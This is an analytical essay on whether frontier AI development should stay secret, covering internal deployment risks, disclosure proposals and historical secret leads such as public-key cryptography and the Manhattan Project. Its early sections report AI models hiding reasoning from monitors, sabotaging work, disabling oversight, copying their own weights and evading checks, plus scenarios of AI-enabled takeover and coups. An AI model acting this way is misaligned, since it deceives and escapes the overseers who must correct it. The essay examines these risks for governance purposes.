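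Kokotajlo also predicts that a secret project's leaders will bring in the president. He might shut the project down if he first heard about it from an employee, but if he already knew, he would probably regard the employee as a traitor. So far, relations between the White House and the companies haven't been nearly that close. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the Commerce Department put export controls on two of its models.

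### What a small group would miss

In Kokotajlo's scenario, a few dozen people have to find out whether the newest AI is trustworthy, and company leaders and a few officials decide which of their warnings to take seriously. They would face unsettled questions. Should the AI obey the company or the government if the two disagree? Is it behaving well because it shares its developers' aims, or because it knows they are testing it? Should they spend months retraining it so that people can follow its reasoning, if that makes it less capable? Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, then did calculations and concluded that it wouldn't. Kokotajlo expects AGI developers to have similar arguments "with fewer calculations and more speculation".

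He distinguishes faults that an AI tries to hide from faults that it doesn't. Developers can find and fix the second kind as they go. Once an AI is more capable than its developers and has broad access to their systems, a single fault of the first kind could be catastrophic. He thinks misalignment that the people in charge fail to notice is the likeliest outcome. (He also gives rough odds for different kinds of misalignment, but they add up to 95% and refer to two types that he never defines, so they don't add much.)

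Insiders gave Mills accounts that make this more plausible. They said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Unreleased models were also behind several serious incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The accounts of hidden reasoning come from unnamed employees. Those accounts are also partly evidence against the argument, because a small group of insiders did notice the problem, but they don't show how much the insiders missed.

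The basic case for openness is that more experts would be more likely to find a particular flaw. If each expert had a 2% chance of finding it, thirty working independently would have a 45% chance, and 300 would be almost certain to find it. Kokotajlo thinks openness could bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. The calculation fails if all the experts use the same methods, or if the AI can fool every one of them. A thousand reviewers might then be no better than thirty, and could be worse if their agreement reassured everyone.

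### AI that builds AI

A flaw matters more if the AI is helping to design its successors. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examines this danger. Staff may use models with weaker safeguards than customers get, including versions that never refuse a request. An internal model might also have permission to change the code that trains the next one. The report found no public evidence about what permissions companies give, but it did find that internal use can last a long time. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it.

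In the report's first scenario, people lose control of an AI. A company gives it the broad task of improving AI research. It cuts training costs to a third, and the impressed developers give it more independence. Ethics reviews and legal checks slow it down. When it quietly works around one of them, its results improve, so training rewards it for evading people. Eventually it evades oversight regularly and gains access to more computing power and to other AI systems, including its successors. By then, the developers may be unable to regain control. The scenario is hypothetical, but researchers have seen parts of it in controlled tests, where models inserted subtle errors into their work, tried to disable their oversight, and tried to copy what they believed were their own weights to another server.

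The report also estimates how fast hidden progress could be. If better methods now triple efficiency each year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, and an internal AI raises this to a ninefold gain, the company would make two years' progress in one, because nine is three times three. Stix and colleagues call this tripling the rate, but it only doubles the speed of research. Research that really went three times as fast would bring a 27-fold gain in a year. In either case, each new system would take over the research and speed it up again, leaving staff less time to test the next one. Outsiders might see nothing unusual, because gains in software don't require new data centres.

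### Seizing power

Kokotajlo's last premise is about the people controlling a secret AGI, and it holds even if the AI has no faults. He expects that they could use it to take over the government, and that even decent people might be tempted to do something less extreme. If they had made reckless decisions along the way, they might fear a trial once the public found out, and ask the AI how to avoid one. He used to think the answer was to make sure good people built AGI first, but he now thinks events will be chaotic enough to tempt them too.

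Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and colleagues at Forethought, a research group, give a more detailed account, which Stix and colleagues use for their second scenario. Traditional coups need the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. A small group with exclusive access to advanced AI could replace many of them with it. The group might exploit military AI that follows illegal orders, because its designers specified its behaviour badly or because somebody secretly trained it to be loyal to them. The group might also hack automated weapons, develop new ones in secret, or paralyse the authorities before they could respond.

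Aschenbrenner argues for a government project partly because the military trains its people to refuse illegal orders. That safeguard fails if AI does the work of the people who would have refused. NSPM-11 addresses part of the problem by barring companies from altering military AI without the government's knowledge, but it does less to guard against a group inside the government.

Nobody has tried anything like this, so the argument rests on how coups work and on what AI might soon be able to do. The argument also assumes that one group is far ahead of everyone else. In late 2026, several companies had models of roughly similar ability, and none could count on a long lead. If legislators, courts and rival companies have comparable AI, they can use it to look for a plot and resist one. Secrecy makes the danger worse mainly because a group could get far ahead without anyone else knowing they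 needed to catch up.

### Rules that apply before release

Governments often regulate what a company does in its own laboratory, as Stix and colleagues show with three American examples. A laboratory must register with the Department of Health and Human Services before it can possess certain dangerous germs and toxins. To register, it needs plans for security, biosafety and emergencies, and the Attorney General assesses the people involved. A company that wants to test-market a new chemical must first convince the Environmental Protection Agency that the trial is safe, and state the largest number of people who could be exposed. Pesticide makers need a permit to test a new product before they can sell it.

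The comparison has limits. The researchers picked industries with dangers similar to those of AI, then concentrated on cases where the government regulates a product before release. These cases show that such rules can work, but not that they are normal. Scientists also have established tests for pesticide toxicity, while no test for scheming (when an AI covertly pursues its own goals) is nearly as reliable. And a pesticide maker shows its safety data to a regulator but doesn't have to invite public comment on every experiment, so the examples support inspection by regulators more than disclosure to the public.

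The report recommends that companies test a model for scheming before staff can use it, and write rules about which staff and AI systems can have access. An internal team would run the tests, and a separate board, preferably of independent experts, would decide whether to allow internal use. Staff and selected government agencies would receive the test results and a description of the model's abilities. Companies and governments would also prepare emergency plans together, and employees would have a protected way to report problems. In return for information, governments could offer help with security or access to energy. The measures would be voluntary, at least at first, so a company competing for a lead might well decline to adopt them.

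Delaney and Acharya explain that competition won't fix the problem because the strictest security is too expensive for any one company, and companies would rather benefit from one another's work on shared software than pay for it themselves. Delaney and Acharya worry about theft and sabotage as well as misaligned AI. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. If a saboteur corrupted a model that helps train others, the damage could spread to each new generation. Delaney and Acharya want companies to tell the government about their best internal models, including how they use and protect them, and want the government to extend its voluntary tests to earlier stages of development.

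### The gap between insiders and the public

A company that finds a model dangerous can delay its release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a late June 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, argues that this seemingly cautious step can make things worse if the company keeps using the model to build better ones, because insiders move ahead while the public's understanding stays where it was.

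According to the post, an AI takeover would probably start during a company's internal use of its models. The company uses a model to build a more capable one, and any bad goals in the first can shape the second. By the time the company considers releasing a system that could take over, it may be too late. The system might pass the safety tests by pretending to be safe, or persuade people to release it. A check just before release therefore protects customers but doesn't cover internal use, which is the riskiest stage.

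In January 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. The paper argues that a company can stop using a dangerous model, but somebody can still steal the weights as long as the company holds them. METR therefore wants models tested before widespread internal use, and their abilities forecast before training begins. It also thinks the public has a right to know about the risks it is exposed to, and may need time to prepare. For instance, people who know that AI can produce a realistic photograph of anything will be more suspicious of photographs.

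The gap widens as progress speeds up, even if the delay stays the same. With the Apollo report's figures, a company that holds back a model for six months while methods improve threefold a year ends up with methods 1.7 times as efficient as those the public can use. If methods improve ninefold a year, the company's are three times as efficient.

Delaney and Acharya view delay more favourably. They call the period before release an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms could use the new model to find and repair flaws before attackers get it. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview worked much the same way. The AI Futures Project post replies that limited releases like this miss most of the benefits, because the wider public doesn't learn what the model can do.

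Which of them is right depends on the danger. A delay helps against hackers if defenders use the time and the model is then released or others catch up anyway. It does nothing against a misaligned model inside the company. The post's author accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term but is unsure about the medium term. The author recommends delaying public release only if the company also slows its development and internal use, and would go further for models close to automating AI research, which companies would have to release before using them for that research. Anthropic seems to accept at least the author's view of the problem, since a spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

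### Rivals and attackers

The strongest objection to openness is that it helps competitors. Kokotajlo once agreed, because he thought that announcing progress towards AGI would start a race and that whoever took the fewest precautions would win. He changed his mind when he came to believe that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that China's government would learn what was happening through spying. In his example, the Manhattan Project's managers kept their secret from Congress, yet Stalin knew more about the bomb than most American legislators did.

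One famous failure doesn't show how often secrecy keeps rivals out. The reply also applies better to China than to other American companies, which presumably don't spy on one another as well as Soviet intelligence did. If a company published its best internal scores, competitors would learn which goals were within reach and could use the news to raise money. Allison and Herzog made the same point about weapons. Rivals could also use a public model to speed up their own research, or train a cheaper one on its answers. The AI Futures Project post calls this faster research "plausibly the biggest downside" of public release, though its author still expects the benefits to outweigh it.

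Much depends on what a leading company would do with a longer lead. If it would spend the time on safety, as Aschenbrenner hopes, then helping its competitors would reduce the time available for that work. If it would keep going at full speed, secrecy would deprive the public of information and give it nothing in return. Several employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profit before safety. Both companies point to measures that could slow them down, and Anthropic has already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Kokotajlo would rather not rely on any company's restraint. He thinks a serious slowdown requires an international agreement, and in July 2026 his group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

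Openness may help attackers too. Kokotajlo suggests that at least 10,000 outside researchers should have access to every model a company still uses internally. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of working for a hostile state, there would be a 63% chance of letting in at least one spy. The spy would not get the weights, though, because the researchers would use the model over a connection that the company monitored heavily and could cut off. The risk is tolerable for a model that finds software bugs, but much less so for one that could design a biological weapon, where one good answer might be enough.

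### What could stay secret

All of these proposals let a company keep some information secret. Kokotajlo wants the public to know what the newest systems can do, but he doesn't want terrorists to get the weights. METR compares dangerous capabilities to newly discovered software flaws, which a responsible finder doesn't announce immediately. By that standard, a company could report that its model had broken into a well-defended network but withhold the details of the attack until the owners of similar networks had repaired them.

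| Proposal | What the public would learn | What selected outsiders would get | What could stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Best internal test scores, the case that the model is safe, and employees' criticism | Monitored access to internal models, for researchers | Weights |
| METR | How the company decides to build larger models and how it limits the risks | Enough for independent experts to examine its safety measures | Details that would weaken security |
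| Stix and colleagues | An outline of the safeguards and who oversees them | Test results and rules for internal use, for government agencies | Most details of a model's abilities |
| Delaney and Acharya | Nothing specific | Abilities, internal uses and security plans, for the government | Anything that would help thieves or rivals |

The main disagreement is over how much to tell the public. Stix and colleagues would give it only "minimal or only high-level information" about internal models, partly because they fear a race. Their plan would let an agency warn the rest of the government, but it would do little about Kokotajlo's fear that officials and company leaders might act together. His proposals would let outsiders criticise their decisions, though he concedes that "the same tiny group of biased people" would still make them. He also isn't confident in his specific recommendations.

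There are now more detailed plans for what companies should disclose about their internal use of AI. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sorts this information into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. But governments and the public still know little about how companies use their AI internally, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out.

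All of this is much harder inside a classified government project. Kokotajlo wants employees to be free to criticise the safety case on social media without anyone vetting their posts, but people with clearances could go to prison for doing so. Officials also couldn't invite thousands of academics to test a model trained on intelligence reports. They could still publish the model's scores on unclassified tests and a redacted safety case. If they refused to do even that, Kokotajlo's argument would count against training AGI in such a project at all.

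## How long a secret lead lasts

Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo disagree partly about whether a secret lead would last long enough to matter. If rivals will match a new AI system within weeks anyway, a government gains little by hiding it and still leaves the public uninformed. But if those weeks are enough to win a war or build something no rival can match, the benefits of hiding it could outweigh almost any harm.

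It is hard to measure how long past leads lasted, because a historian needs to know both when a government made the discovery in secret and when somebody else made it independently. Both dates are known for public-key cryptography. British government mathematicians worked it out between 1970 and 1974, American academics published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977, and Britain revealed its own work only in 1997.

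### A padlock that anyone can close

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, and any courier who carried it might sell it. Banks sent vetted dispatch riders across the country with keys in padlocked briefcases, and the US government moved tons of keys around the world, as Singh recounts in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*.

In public-key cryptography, the receiver makes a pair of keys, gives one to everybody and keeps the other. Singh compares the public key to an open padlock. Bob leaves hundreds of his open padlocks in post offices, and anyone who wants to write to him puts the message in a box and snaps one shut on it. Only Bob can open the box, and he never has to send his key to anyone.

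James Ellis worked for the branch of GCHQ (Government Communications Headquarters, the successor to Bletchley Park) that protects British communications. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalled that everyone, himself included, had thought it impossible to communicate secretly without first sharing a key. They reasoned that a receiver who knew no more than an eavesdropper could read no more. Then he came across a wartime Bell Telephone report whose unknown author suggested that the receiver of a phone call add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. The noise would mask the call from an eavesdropper, and the callers would not need a shared key because the receiver took part in the encryption.

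Ellis wondered in bed one night whether written messages could work the same way, and proved within minutes that they could. In his paper of January 1970, he imagined three enormous tables, which an eavesdropper may also have. The receiver picks a secret random number, looks it up in the first table and sends the sender the result. The sender looks up that result and the message together in the second table, and sends back the entry. The receiver then looks up this entry and the secret number in the third table, which gives the message. An eavesdropper would have to work backwards through the first table to find the secret number, which takes too long if the numbers are large. Nobody could build such tables, so GCHQ needed a mathematical function to replace them.

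Clifford Cocks found a method of non-secret encryption in 1973, within six weeks of joining GCHQ. His mentor described the problem to him one afternoon, and he had the basis of a solution that night, according to Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*. The method relies on the fact that multiplying two prime numbers is easy but recovering them from a large product is very hard. In the scheme in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973), the receiver picks primes P and Q and announces only their product, N. The sender raises the message to the power N, divides by N and sends the remainder.

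Suppose P is 3 and Q is 5, so N is 15, and the message is the number 7. The sender divides 7^15 by 15 and transmits the remainder, 13. The receiver looks for a number P′ such that P × P′ leaves 1 when divided by Q − 1. Since 3 × 3 = 9 leaves 1 when divided by 4, P′ is 3. Likewise, Q′ is 1, because 5 × 1 leaves 1 when divided by P − 1, which is 2. The receiver divides 13^3 by 5, which leaves 2, and 13^1 by 3, which leaves 1. The only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 5 and 1 when divided by 3 is 7, the original message.

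Cocks estimated that the work of factorising a number N grows roughly with the fourth root of N. For a 100-digit N, that comes to about 10^25 steps.

Cocks's friend Malcolm Williamson described a second method in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974). He later simplified it into a way for two people to agree on a key in public. Suppose everyone knows the numbers 3 and 17. One person secretly chooses 7 and sends the remainder when 3^7 is divided by 17, which is 11. The other secretly chooses 6 and sends 15, calculated the same way. The first raises 15 to the power 7, the second raises 11 to the power 6, and both divide by 17 and get the same remainder, 8, which is their key. An eavesdropper sees 11 and 15 but can't work out the key from them if the numbers are of realistic size.

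### The same ideas in public

In June 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford presented the general idea at a computing conference, but they did not yet have a function that worked. According to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, which draws on NSA files, Ellis wrote in a classified paper that July that the Americans' concept was achievable but that they had little idea how to do it. A month later they had found a way, the same key exchange as Williamson's, and they published it in November. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT followed with RSA, a slightly more general version of Cocks's cipher. Cocks found out when he read about it in *Scientific American*.

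GCHQ's lead therefore lasted almost six and a half years on the general idea and about three years and four months on Cocks's cipher. Its lead on the key exchange is harder to measure. Ellis said that Williamson thought of the exchange long before writing it down, but Williamson's memo is dated August 10, 1976, three months before Diffie and Hellman published.

GCHQ's secrecy lasted much longer than its lead. Andrew Arenth, an NSA official, wrote in October 1976 that non-secret encryption, GCHQ's name for public-key cryptography, was "a 'SECRET' no longer". GCHQ kept its own role hidden for another 21 years. Singh reports that it was about to go public in 1987 when Peter Wright, a retired intelligence officer, published his memoir *Spycatcher*, and the embarrassment made officials cautious. LinuxSecurity's *GCHQ's Role In Advancing Public Key Cryptography For Online Security* instead attributes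 the secrecy to a wish to hide how closely GCHQ was working with the NSA. In 1997, Cocks was due to give a public talk on a related subject and expected awkward questions. GCHQ put the first papers online on December 16, three weeks after Ellis died.

Some historians had doubts. Campbell's *Going to War over Prime Numbers* reported in 1999 that GCHQ had released only retyped copies of the originals, so nobody outside the agency could confirm the dates or wording. Arenth's 1976 memo removes much of the doubt because it refers to a top secret paper that Williamson wrote in 1974.

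### Why GCHQ made so little of it

Cocks's explanation is that Ellis had wanted to save money on distributing keys, but GCHQ concluded, correctly in Cocks's view, that the special hardware would be too expensive and too slow. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (1976), Williamson guessed that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to agree on 1,600 bits of key.

Williamson was also unsure that the method was safe. He wrote that he had "come to doubt the whole theory", because he could not prove that an eavesdropper would need a lot of work to break it. He thought published research on the complexity of calculations might help, but regretted that he lacked the background to understand it. Campbell points out that an academic could have asked the best specialists anywhere, while Williamson could ask only people who knew the secret.

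The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1998) offered a third explanation in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*. He argued that GCHQ never saw what the method was good for, because soldiers belong to a hierarchy that can hand down keys and they rarely need to write in secret to strangers. He went too far in claiming that the British did not think of it as a solution to the problem of managing keys, since Ellis started from that problem. But GCHQ does seem to have missed digital signatures, which let the owner of a private key mark a message in a way that anyone can check with the public key and nobody else can forge.

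Unlike soldiers, businesses had the problem that public-key encryption solved. In 1978, Hellman described commercial interest in encryption as almost explosive, because companies were moving their records and messages onto computers. Public-key methods later secured most payments on the internet. Although America's British allies at GCHQ already had the idea, a leading American designer of equipment for checking arms control treaties also learned of it from *Scientific American*, according to Campbell, and started work at once. By 1986, sealed American boxes around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan were using RSA.

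Ellis believed that cryptography is worth most when possible adversaries know least about it. Campbell thinks the case refutes him, but it does so only for inventions that become more useful as more people adopt them. Bletchley's method of reading Enigma, by contrast, would have become useless if the Germans had used it to test their own cipher. Keeping strong encryption from foreign governments also had some benefit. In 1979 the NSA mathematician Robert Kibler worried that his agency would lose its technical advantage as others learned what only it had known, but Bomgardner concludes that the NSA kept doing its job successfully.

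Ellis and Diffie met in a Cheltenham pub in 1982. According to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*, Ellis told Diffie "you did more with it than we did". Ellis reported in a classified memo about the evening that he had given almost nothing away, and he may have left that remark out.

### Other secret leads

Leads in other fields have varied widely in length.

| Lead | Secret discovery | Rival or public match | Disclosure | Length of lead |
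|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the Vigenère cipher | Charles Babbage, about 1854 | Friedrich Kasiski, 1863 | 20th century | About 9 years |
| Reading Enigma | Britain, 1940 | Germany did not find out during the war | 1973–74 | Until the war ended |
| Colossus, an electronic computer | Britain, 1944 | ENIAC, 1946 | 1975 | 2 years |
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 1945 | 4 years |
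| Idea of public-key cryptography | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 1997 | 6 years |
| Cocks's cipher | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 1997 | 3 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, 1974 | Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, 1990 | 1994 | 16 years |

The Vigenère cipher shifts each letter by an amount set by a repeating keyword. Singh thinks the British government kept Babbage's success in breaking it secret so it could read enemy messages during the Crimean War. Differential cryptanalysis attacks a cipher by comparing how it encrypts pairs of similar messages. The atomic bomb differs from these cases because its existence was public from August 1945, yet the American lead still lasted four years.

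An average of these figures would mean little, because they leave out leads that are still secret, which could include the longest ones. Ellis wrote that the agencies normally release such secrets only once further secrecy clearly has no benefit, so a lead that still gives an advantage is likely to be missing. Very short leads are probably missing too, since people rarely write histories of leads that lasted only a few weeks. Some claims are also impossible to check. Bobby Inman, a director of the NSA, said that his agency had discovered public-key methods in the early 1970s, but nobody has substantiated this, and Campbell suspects that Inman had heard about the British work.

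### How far ahead the leading AI models are

Estimates of leads in AI are in months. The America First Policy Institute estimated that the gap between undisclosed and public models was two months in early 2026, but did not show how it reached that figure. The gap varies by model. OpenAI, for example, announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later.

This gap is probably growing. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives several reasons in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026). Before a release, a company has to build filters against misuse, design the product, consult its lawyers and train the model for tasks such as making slides, none of which helps its own AI research. Each release may also anger workers who fear for their jobs and prompt regulation. A company that expects to reach superintelligence first also has less reason to care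 about this year's sales. What insiders told Mills about unreleased models fits Patel's argument, but it is hard to estimate the gap in months from their accounts.

The leading American AI companies have public models of similar capability. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Near the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150, with overlapping margins of error. Epoch AI later found that a gap of 8 points corresponded to about four months, so the 4 points between Google and Anthropic represent about two months. The gap between a company's hidden and public models is roughly as large, so an outsider who compares public models can't be confident about which company is ahead.

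Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. *China Daily*'s more recent *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3% in October, the lowest on record. In November, however, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months, as export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) took effect. Both could be right, because a small difference in score can represent months of progress. On Epoch's index, four months is about 5% of a score of 150. *China Daily* is also a state newspaper with an interest in the result.

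The gap between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, is another measure of how long a lead lasts. It averaged four months in the first part of 2026. On tests of hacking ability, it was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

All these figures depend on how the analyst measures the gap. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, notes that scores jump with each new release, so a follower rarely matches a leader's score exactly. Suppose the best American score is 140 in January and 150 in July, and a Chinese model scores 145 in October. The Chinese developer is nine months behind if compared with the January model, but three months behind if compared with the July model. Scaling01 prefers to draw a smooth line through the American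 scores, which would put the gap at six months. None of these methods can count models that nobody outside the company has tested, and Chinese companies presumably have some too.

### What the months are worth

One way to measure a lead is by how much extra computing power a rival would need to cancel it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result about sixfold each year. At that rate, a rival m months behind would need 6^(m/12) times as much computing power to match the leader. Aschenbrenner's older estimate of threefold a year gives lower figures.

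| Gap | Months | Worth at threefold a year | Worth at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed and public models, early 2026 | 2 | 1.20 times | 1.35 times |
| Open-weight and closed models, early 2026 | 4 | 1.44 times | 1.82 times |
| Chinese and US models, 2023–2025 average | 7 | 1.90 times | 2.84 times |
| One year | 12 | 3 times | 6 times |

A rival could make up for a two-month lead with 35% more computing power than the leader, which a large American competitor might manage. A Chinese developer seven months behind would need almost three times the leader's computing power, which export controls make difficult. If methods improved at this pace throughout, a lead as long as GCHQ's with Cocks's cipher would be equivalent to having almost 400 times the computing power.

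The conversion holds only if better methods explain the whole lead, but some of it may come from more chips or better data. It also doesn't measure what a model can do at a particular moment. If a model can break into networks that nobody has yet learned to defend, its owner could do a great deal in two months. A model that trails the leaders can be dangerous too. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was more than half a year behind the best closed models at hacking. In October 2026 Epoch AI's researchers used it on security fixes for the Firefox browser that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

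A lead of a few months also means a larger gap in capability than it used to. Epoch AI found that scores on its index of AI capabilities had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

### How a small lead could grow

Most of the leads in the table did not help their owners make the next discovery. Reading Enigma messages helped the British keep reading them, but it did not make their mathematicians think faster. AI might be different, because companies use each model to help develop its successor.

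In a hypothetical race, two companies progress at the same ordinary speed, and one is two months ahead. The leader then builds a model that doubles the speed of its research, and keeps it secret. By the time the rival builds an equally good model two months later, the leader has made four months of ordinary progress, which doubles the gap in ability. At sixfold gains per year, the lead is now equivalent to having 1.82 times the rival's computing power, up from 1.35 times. If the model had made research ten times as fast, the leader would be 20 months of ordinary progress ahead, equivalent to about 20 times the computing power.

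The rival is still two months behind on the calendar, though, and will stay two months behind as long as it follows the same path at the same speeds. The time gap grows only if something else changes, for example if the leader uses its advantage to buy up chips or sabotage the rival. The rival can shorten the gap by stealing the model or copying the leader's methods.

Secrecy matters a great deal in this example. If the leader released its tenfold model at once and the rival could use it equally well, both would speed up together. The rival would still be two months of ordinary progress behind, but that progress would take only about six days at the new speed. Delaney and Acharya make this point in commercial terms when they ask why a company would release an automated researcher that could help competitors catch up.

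Patel proposes that no company should use a model to build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. The public version could refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it for that purpose. In the example above, this rule would delay the growth of the lead by three months but not prevent it, because the rival would also have to wait 90 days. Its main benefit would be that governments and outside researchers could see what the model can do before its developer uses it to build the next one.

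AI already seems to be speeding up this work. The America First Policy Institute cites a report from Anthropic that Anthropic's staff each produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they had on average before 2025, and that AI wrote more than 80% of it. But code is only part of research. If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips, even an AI that did all the other work instantly would only double their speed.

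Forecasters disagree about how soon AI could take over the research. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 gave a unanimous forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Later that month, in a debate on Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

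They also disagree about how much a lead in the laboratory would matter outside it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. If they are right, a government with a model 20 months ahead might still spend much of that time on procurement, training and testing before the model changed the balance of power. Offensive hacking is the most likely exception, since an agency can use a new model for it without first reorganising an army.

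## Whether secrecy keeps out rivals or overseers

A spy who copies the work can quickly erase a lead of several months, so the case for secret AI depends on whether secrecy keeps rivals out. Critics of secrecy think it mainly keeps out legislators and ministers. Kokotajlo makes this argument by comparing what Stalin and Congress knew about the atomic bomb. This could happen because rivals send spies, who ignore the rules, while overseers usually have to ask an official and often stop if the official says no.

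Historians can now tell who learned what, and when, in three programmes: the American atomic bomb, the decryption of Soviet spies' telegrams known as Venona, and the CIA's secret ownership of the Swiss firm Crypto AG. These programmes are famous partly because somebody important didn't know about them, so they aren't a random sample.

### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, employed about 125,000 people at its peak and cost roughly $2 billion. The historian Alex Wellerstein describes nuclear secrecy as practices that result in "some people knowing things, and other people not" (*Restricted Data*, 2021, quoted in RJISSF's *Roundtable 15 11*). By his account, the project's security staff kept the secret from Germany, Japan, Congress and the American public, but not from the Soviet Union.

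General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, feared that Congress would cut off the money or investigate him after the war. At first the War Department paid for the work from funds that Congress had approved under vague headings. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told three House leaders about the project, and in June he told four senators. These seven helped get the money approved without telling their colleagues what it was for.

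Harry Truman, then a senator, was not among them, although he chaired the committee that investigated waste in war contracts. When his staff asked about a huge plant in Washington state in June 1943, Stimson told him by telephone that it belonged to a very important secret development, and Truman promised to drop the matter. Somebody had leaked part of the secret by July, when Truman wrote to a former Senate colleague that the plant was for a weapon that would make "a terrific explosion". But he couldn't question officials about costs or plans with only a rumour to go on. When he asked again in March 1944, Stimson refused and complained in his diary that Truman was a nuisance.

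Truman became vice president in January 1945 and president on April 12, when Roosevelt died. Stimson mentioned the weapon to him that evening, and he and Groves briefed Truman fully on April 25. The first atomic bomb fell on Hiroshima on August 6.

When Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had a new weapon, Stalin had known about the atomic bomb project for years. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had fled to Britain, began passing material from the British bomb project to Soviet intelligence in 1941. He moved to New York at the end of 1943 and to the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in August 1944. Ted Hall, a 19-year-old physicist there, offered to spy for the Soviets that autumn because he didn't want the United States to be able to blackmail the Soviet Union. At least four Soviet agents worked at Los Alamos, according to the CIA's *Venona* (1996), a documentary history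 by Robert Louis Benson and Michael Warner. Two of them separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which reassured Soviet scientists that it wasn't a trap.

The FBI was responsible for catching spies, but it was slow to learn of the Manhattan Project. Its director, J. Edgar Hoover, allegedly first heard of the project in spring 1943, when his agents eavesdropped on a Communist Party official in California. Army intelligence handled the project's security and did not get on with the FBI.

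The Army worked hard to stop people talking about the Manhattan Project. Its records list more than 1,500 cases in which project information reached someone unauthorised, but only about 100 of suspected espionage. In March 1944, for example, *The Cleveland Press* printed a columnist's account of a "forbidden city" in New Mexico that named J. Robert Oppenheimer as the man in charge. Groves later told Congress that his security staff had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions rather than disloyalty. This kind of security works well against gossip, and so helps keep information from the public and Congress, but it is less effective against disciplined spies, who don't gossip.

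The spying probably saved the Soviet Union some time in building its first bomb, a copy of the American one, which it tested in August 1949. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, estimates that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen material. Michael Gordin, another historian, doubts that the spying saved them much time, because they checked everything so laboriously. If Holloway is right, perfect secrecy would have lengthened the American lead by perhaps two or three years, from four years to six or seven.

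Openness also helped the Soviet Union. Five days after Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, a history of the project that left out many technical details. Soviet engineers used it as a checklist of problems to solve. Officials released it partly because they thought citizens ought to understand such a weapon, and partly to show former employees what they could safely discuss. Informing the whole public therefore helped a rival, but there is no sign that informing the seven congressional leaders did.

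### Venona

Venona was the US Army's effort to read the telegrams that Soviet officials in America exchanged with Moscow. A Soviet clerk replaced words with numbers from a codebook, then disguised the numbers by adding random digits from a one-time pad. If nobody else has the pad and each page is used only once, the message is unbreakable. But in early 1942, while Germany was invading, the Soviet manufacturers of the pads printed duplicates of more than 35,000 pages.

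Suppose a clerk hides the code group 4271 by adding the random digits 8516 without carrying, which gives 2787. Another clerk adds the same random digits to 1930 and gets 9446. An analyst who subtracts 9446 from 2787, digit by digit without borrowing, gets 3341. Subtracting 1930 from 4271 the same way also gives 3341, because the random digits cancel. The analyst knows the difference between the two code groups, but not the groups themselves. With enough pairs of messages, analysts could work out the random digits and then reconstruct the codebook.

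Gene Grabeel, a former schoolteacher, began the work at Arlington Hall in Virginia on February 1, 1943. In December 1946 the linguist Meredith Gardner read a 1944 telegram that listed scientists working on the atomic bomb. William Weisband, a Russian-speaking adviser who was also a Soviet agent, watched him read it.

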